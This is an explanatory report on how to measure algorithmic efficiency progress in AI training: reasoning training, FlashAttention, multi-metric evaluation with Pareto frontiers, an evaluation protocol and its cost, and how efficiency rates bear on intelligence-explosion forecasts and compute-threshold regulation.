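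About half of Claude's gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from letting the model think for longer, which increased its output 10- to 20-fold. That half replaces training compute with inference compute, so counting it as training efficiency without reporting the extra inference compute would overstate progress. The gain also depends on the task. Reasoning models did no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken.

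Epoch AI calls the training run implied by very large gains a "purely fictional hypothetical", because there is not enough text for it. The only yearly rate for post-training that Ho found is an informal figure of 3× from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning.

Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning training creates new abilities. According to *EvoLM* (2025), some studies find that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, helps models generalise, while another suggests that it may not produce fundamentally new ways of reasoning. If the original model can solve a problem in one of many attempts, reasoning training mainly saves inference compute, and the fair comparison is with the compute used by those attempts. If the original model can't solve the problem even with many attempts, there may be no earlier compute figure to compare with.

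### Whether enabling techniques count as progress

Byrnes offers one way to sort these improvements. He says he wrote his article quickly and is not an expert, and his figures are rough guesses.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Optimizers, mixture-of-experts | Under 10× since 2018, beyond the transformer itself |
| Longer texts | Forms of attention that need less memory | None |
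| Optimisations for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower precision | Perhaps 20× over a crude early version |
| Data | Expert-written text, distillation | No general figure |
| Changes he does not express as efficiency | Reasoning training, tools, images | None |

To check that his estimates are plausible, he divides the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimisations and 8× from data. Because he chose factors that multiply to 600, the split shows only that his account is possible.

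One option is to record FlashAttention as a saving. It shows no gain in FLOPs, but according to Byrnes it makes training up to about 3× faster in some set-ups. That figure is useful, but it doesn't capture the ability to train on texts that were previously too long. The speedup is also limited, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%.

Savings of this kind are easy to count twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% utilisation, then buys more of them, and communication delays reduce utilisation to 40%. If its engineers bring it back to 60%, they make training 1.5 times faster, but an estimate of the larger cluster's compute that assumed 60% utilisation already includes that gain. A reader of Byrnes's article listed utilisation figures for large training runs, which ranged from 30% in 2019 to 55% in 2024 and were back at 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. Engineers did a great deal of work in those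 years, much of it to keep ever larger clusters busy.

The second option is to record newly reachable results, such as the longest text a developer can train on with a given set of chips in a given time. This captures the biggest change FlashAttention made. Each record must state the chips and time allowed, since what is reachable depends on them, and include a test that the model makes good use of the longer text. These results can't be combined into a yearly multiplier, but a list of them is more informative than a ratio whose denominator nobody can measure.

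Leaving FlashAttention out is reasonable for a narrower question, such as how many FLOPs a model needs to reach a given loss on short texts. One of the researchers behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defended its scope on similar grounds, saying that techniques for long texts and reinforcement learning are important but outside what the paper was meant to explain. The narrow figure becomes misleading when someone uses it to measure all progress, because it leaves out FlashAttention's contribution.

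Some of Byrnes's critics would count more as savings than he does. One reader argued that reasoning training should count as savings, because a small model with it can match a larger one without it. In the discussion of Scher's catch-up estimate, one participant compared reasoning training to the transformer, which everyone accepts as algorithmic progress, but allowed that the extra inference compute might make the comparison unfair. The reader's argument works for scores that the larger model has reached, but not for scores that no model without reasoning training has come near.

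A different weakness of Byrnes's scheme is that it gives each technique only one category. He files FlashAttention under optimisations, though it also helped make longer texts practical. Sorting effects instead of techniques avoids this problem. FlashAttention's faster training on texts of 2,048 tokens is a saving, and its ability to handle 131,072 tokens within a given budget is a new result. The effects of reasoning training can be split in the same way, with gains up to the highest score an ordinary model has reached counted as savings and scores above it as new results.

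## Combining several measures in one evaluation

A new training method can use fewer FLOPs and fail less often but take longer to run. To judge it overall, an evaluator can convert every measure to money, combine the measures into a weighted index, or keep them separate and report the Pareto frontier.

### Costs that evaluations leave out

The result of an evaluation depends first on which resources the evaluator counts. In *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) list eight resources that an AI system can need: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human labour, computation, network facilities and time. They also checked what researchers had reported about 20 systems that learned to play Atari games. Nearly all the papers gave full performance figures, but by their count none covered hardware and almost none covered human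 labour.

Using several measures also separates the resources needed to build a system from those needed to adapt it to each use. Some early speech-recognition systems needed hours of customisation for every user, while later ones did not. A general system can therefore justify using much more training compute, even though it would look like a step backwards if training compute were the only measure.

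Other burdens fall on people outside the company. Automated call centres cut companies' labour costs but took up customers' time. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues do not count them as a Pareto improvement, although they may have raised profits, because customers ended up worse off.

### How prices and deadlines change the answer

This invented example compares two new methods with a baseline. In it, developers find failures halfway through a run and then start again, so the last two rows use the expected-compute formula for failed runs.

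| | Baseline | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per run | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Time per run | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Chance of success | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Expected FLOPs | 1.056 | 0.844 | 1.055 |
| Expected time | 1.056 | 1.203 | 1.055 |

Method A wins on compute and loses on time. Method B about breaks even on both.

If a baseline run takes 30 days on chips that rent for $100,000 a day, the expected bill is $3.17 million for the baseline and for B, and $3.61 million for A. A would be cheaper than the baseline only if more than 41% of the baseline's costs depended on FLOPs rather than time, and hardly any do for a developer who rents chips by the hour. But if better code let A run at the baseline's utilisation, a run would take 24 days and the expected bill would fall to $2.53 million, so A's saving in FLOPs is worth publishing even though it doesn't yet lower the bill.

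Deadlines change the ranking again. This table gives the chance of having a finished model in time:

| Deadline | Baseline | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 days | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 33 days | 90% | 0% | 99% |
| 40 days | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 46 days | 99% | 90% | 99% |

If missing a 40-day deadline costs $5 million, the expected penalty is $500,000 with the baseline and $50,000 with B. B is then clearly better, although it uses as much compute on average as the baseline. But B would always miss a 31-day deadline, because even a successful run takes 31.5 days.

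### Converting everything to money

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe the general form of this calculation as a utility function, which in the simplest case is the benefit of a system's performance minus the cost of each resource. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, apply the idea to running language models:

cost per question = price of running the model + price of waiting × waiting time + price of an error × chance of an error.

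One evaluation compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on hard mathematics problems. If waiting costs nothing, reasoning models are the better choice once an error costs more than $0.01. If waiting costs $10 a minute, they are the better choice only once an error costs more than $10. The same measurements can therefore favour either kind of model, depending on the cost of errors and waiting.

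The prices used to combine measures are often little more than guesses. Zellinger and Thomson put the price of an error in medical diagnosis at about $1,000, but their own calculation comes to $333. That calculation is also based on malpractice payouts by doctors, so it leaves out most of the harm to patients. They address the uncertainty by repeating the comparison over a range of prices, since the same model is often best across much of the range.

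Users also value the same improvement differently. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of a discovery that brings a modest speed-up but needs far more compute, which may benefit a large technology company a lot but an individual researcher hardly at all. They conclude that a single utility function for everyone is too simple.

### Weighting the measures into an index

An index combines measures using weights instead of prices. *Dynaboard* (2021), a platform for evaluating language models, converts speed, memory use, fairness and robustness into units of performance, then takes a weighted average of these and accuracy. Accuracy gets half the weight by default, but users can change the weights.

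The result depends on how the evaluator expresses each measure as well as on its weight. In the invented example, an evaluator could give equal weight to FLOPs, time and reliability, each relative to the baseline, with lower scores better:

| How the index expresses reliability | Baseline | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Attempts per success | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

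B's failure rate is a tenth of the baseline's, but it needs only 9% fewer attempts per success. Both figures are correct, yet B is far ahead of A in one row and slightly behind it in the other. An index with fixed weights is convenient for a leaderboard, but it hides the choice between measures like these.

Weighted scores can also miss good options. Suppose three models cost $1, $5 and $9 and score 60, 70 and 100. The middle model is on the Pareto frontier, but no fixed exchange rate between dollars and points makes it the best choice. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) studied ways of assigning models to roles in an AI workflow. On one question-answering benchmark, only 6 of the 15 options on the frontier were best under at least one exchange rate. Those six covered over 99.9% of the area under the frontier, so the loss from missing the other nine was small.

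### Reporting a Pareto frontier

A Pareto frontier combines several measures without assigning them prices or weights. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count a result as progress if it improves the frontier in a region that some user cares about. Among DeepMind's Go-playing systems, for example, AlphaGo Zero made the first AlphaGo obsolete because it played better, used less compute and learned without human games.

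The frontier still depends on the measures chosen. AlphaZero could learn chess and shogi as well as Go, but it was not on the frontier because the chart had no measure of generality. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues would also credit methods that are just behind the frontier but very different from the leading ones, since these methods may overtake the leading ones later.

A Pareto frontier often doesn't identify a single best method. In the invented example, all three methods are on the frontier if the measures are FLOPs, time and failure rate. If the measures are expected FLOPs and expected time, B removes the baseline from the frontier, but by a margin of 0.02%, which no realistic experiment could detect.

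Some of the differences between systems on a real cost-accuracy frontier may also be due to chance. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) plots AI agents' accuracy against cost and marks those on the frontier. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) re-analysed the leaderboard's data on seven benchmarks. In 27 of 35 steps from one agent on the frontier to the next more expensive one, the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. On 48 software-engineering tasks, a run that cost $170.78 scored 14.6 percentage points higher than one that cost $34.16, but that gap could have been due to chance. On a programming benchmark with 307 tasks, by contrast, all four steps were statistically significant.

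The costs plotted on a frontier can also be wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated costs from token counts and found that one run listed at $489.29 should have been listed at $41.76, a factor of 11.7 lower, because of how the original figure treated reused text. A frontier is still the best default for publication, because readers can apply their own prices to it, but it needs error bars and a common method for counting costs.

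### A practical protocol

An evaluation that compares an old and a new training method on all these measures could work as follows:

1. Use several targets and at least three compute budgets, each ten times the last. Savings can change with scale, and slightly easier targets can reorder a ranking. The length of training matters as well. According to Kasimbeg and colleagues, Wen and colleagues found Muon ahead on shorter runs and two other optimizers, SOAP and Kron, ahead on longer ones.
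2. Give both methods the same number of tuning trials, count the compute those trials use, and publish the best result after 1, 5 and 20 trials. In AlgoPerf's tests of four optimizers, DiLoCo had the best expected score with up to five trials, but NAdamW and Muon overtook it with more.
3. Repeat runs with different seeds and report every failure. AlgoPerf's first competition repeated each test five times and took the median, so a method could get a valid result even if it missed the target twice. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from 99% takes about 100 runs of each method.
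4. Use the same stated machines and software for both methods. If the machines change, run the main older methods again, since times on the old machines are no longer comparable.
5. Meter the energy of the whole server. FLOPs and time do not reliably predict it, and a chip's own sensor misses work that a method moves to other components.
6. Disclose the compute behind any teacher model or synthetic data, and the hours people spent on data and tuning. Readers can then include or exclude these costs, depending on whether they already have a teacher.
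7. List newly reachable results separately, with the hardware and time allowed, because they have no finite cost under the old method.

The formula in *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) shows why the last step is necessary. It divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success to get the expected cost of a correct answer. If no model can solve the problem, that cost is infinite, so *Cost-of-Pass* includes a human expert's fee as an alternative. This works for examination questions, but training a model on very long texts has no human equivalent.

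### What the protocol would cost

Kasimbeg and colleagues report that scoring one submission to the first AlgoPerf competition took about 3,469 hours on the external-tuning track and 1,847 hours on the self-tuning track, on machines with eight V100 chips each.

A version for language models could need less compute, because most of the runs can be small. The table below assumes H100 chips at 40% utilisation. At each of the three smaller budgets, each method gets 20 tuning trials and 10 repeats, and the smallest budget adds 100 runs to measure the failure rate. At the largest budget, each method runs three times with settings extrapolated from the smaller runs.

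| FLOPs per run | Runs per method | H100-hours for both methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 130 | 180 |
| 10¹⁹ | 30 | 420 |
| 10²⁰ | 30 | 4,200 |
| 10²¹ | 3 | 4,200 |

The whole evaluation takes about 9,000 chip-hours, or $18,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour, before staff costs. A university group could afford that. But one run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 3,000 times as much compute, so only the largest developers can check whether a gain lasts to that scale. The failure rate at 10¹⁸ FLOPs may also differ for larger models.

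Existing benchmarks cover parts of the protocol. AlgoPerf fixes the hardware, limits tuning and requires repeated runs, but each task has only one model size and one official target. The NanoGPT speedrun has fixed hardware and a statistical test, and MLPerf Power has rules for metering energy. None of the three counts the compute used to train a teacher model.

### Why the choice matters for forecasts

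Some forecasts depend heavily on the measured rate of efficiency progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, models whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without growth in computing hardware or human staff. In the model, this requires AI to become capable of more research tasks fast enough. Because the hardware for running it is fixed, AI must also become efficient fast enough at the tasks it can already do.

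The test for efficiency is a ratio:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort.

If the ratio is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency. Tadepalli estimates that research effort grows at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year, based on staff numbers at leading laboratories. For efficiency he combines four published rates. The last column shows what the ratio would be if he had used each rate alone:

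| What the source measures | Growth rate per year | Yearly factor | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference price at a fixed GPQA Diamond score, after hardware | 1.17 | 3.2× | 1.36 |
| Training compute for language models | 0.99 | 2.7× | 1.15 |
| Training compute for image classifiers | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.1× | 0.10 |

He gives half the weight to the inference price and a sixth to each of the others. This produces a rate of 0.92 and a ratio of 1.07, just above the threshold. The equivalent ratio for capability is 3.45.

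Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges. Progress accelerated by itself in 49% of them, though he stresses that this figure is not the probability that it will happen. Uncertainty about efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty over the outcome, while the other five inputs together accounted for 24%. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

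The estimated rates of progress differ by an order of magnitude, partly because the sources measure different things. The lowest rate deliberately excludes gains that depend on scale, such as the switch from LSTMs to transformers. There is some reason to take this rate seriously in a model that holds hardware fixed, because part of the measured progress came from old inventions becoming more useful as compute grew, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing. But Tadepalli's model concerns the compute used to run AI systems, so he gives most weight to inference prices.

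That choice also has a weakness, because the inference figure comes only from models on the Pareto frontier of price and score. Without this filter, the same data show no efficiency progress once hardware improvements are accounted for. Counting that as a rate of zero in Tadepalli's average would lower the ratio from 1.07 to about 0.4. The filter may well be justified, but removing it would move the result from just above the threshold to far below it.

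### Compute thresholds in regulation

Some regulations and proposed treaties use training compute to decide which models need oversight. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends this approach because compute is objective and measurable, and lets governments act before a dangerous capability appears. The weakness is that efficiency progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. For a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOPs today, the amount needed in three years depends on the assumed rate:

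| Yearly reduction | FLOPs needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 1.12× | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× | 4 × 10²³ |
| 10× | 1 × 10²² |
| 60× | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

At the lowest rate, a threshold would stay useful for years, but at the highest, a single H100 could train the model in under two days. The 60× figure is an estimate of catch-up progress over a short period, and that rate is unlikely to continue for three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that even at 3× a year, a run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024, so inspectors would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips.

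Regulators can lower a compute threshold as methods improve, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission do so without a new law. *The Closing Window* predicts that this will eventually stop working and proposes restricting research that would weaken the threshold. It also describes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

Training compute also doesn't account for some ways to gain capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists longer reasoning at the time of use, distillation, and fine-tuning, which typically needs less than 1% of the original training compute. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

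The right efficiency measure depends on the rule it is meant to inform. If strong models are widely available as teachers, a regulator needs to know how little compute it takes to produce a distilled copy, not counting the teacher's training. If a treaty stops anyone from training stronger teachers, that figure overstates how fast the compute needed for new capabilities would fall, and the rate of progress without distillation is more relevant.

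### The case for a single number

A threshold or a forecast's growth rate has to be a single number. Tadepalli's model, for example, has only one input for efficiency progress, so it could not use a frontier with seven measures.

Using a single measure, such as compute, allows comparisons over longer periods. Analysts can often estimate the FLOPs used to train a model from 2012, but they can rarely recover its energy use, its failed runs or the hours people spent tuning it. Requiring all of these would limit comparisons to the last few years.

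Another drawback of reporting many measures is that developers can advertise whichever one improved. Choosing a fixed headline measure before the results are known leaves less room for this. It works best if the target and reference method stay the same from year to year, and if the evaluator publishes the value at two or three compute budgets. Ho and colleagues put many benchmarks on one capability scale and checked progress both by how much less compute a fixed capability needed and by how much capability rose at a fixed amount of compute.
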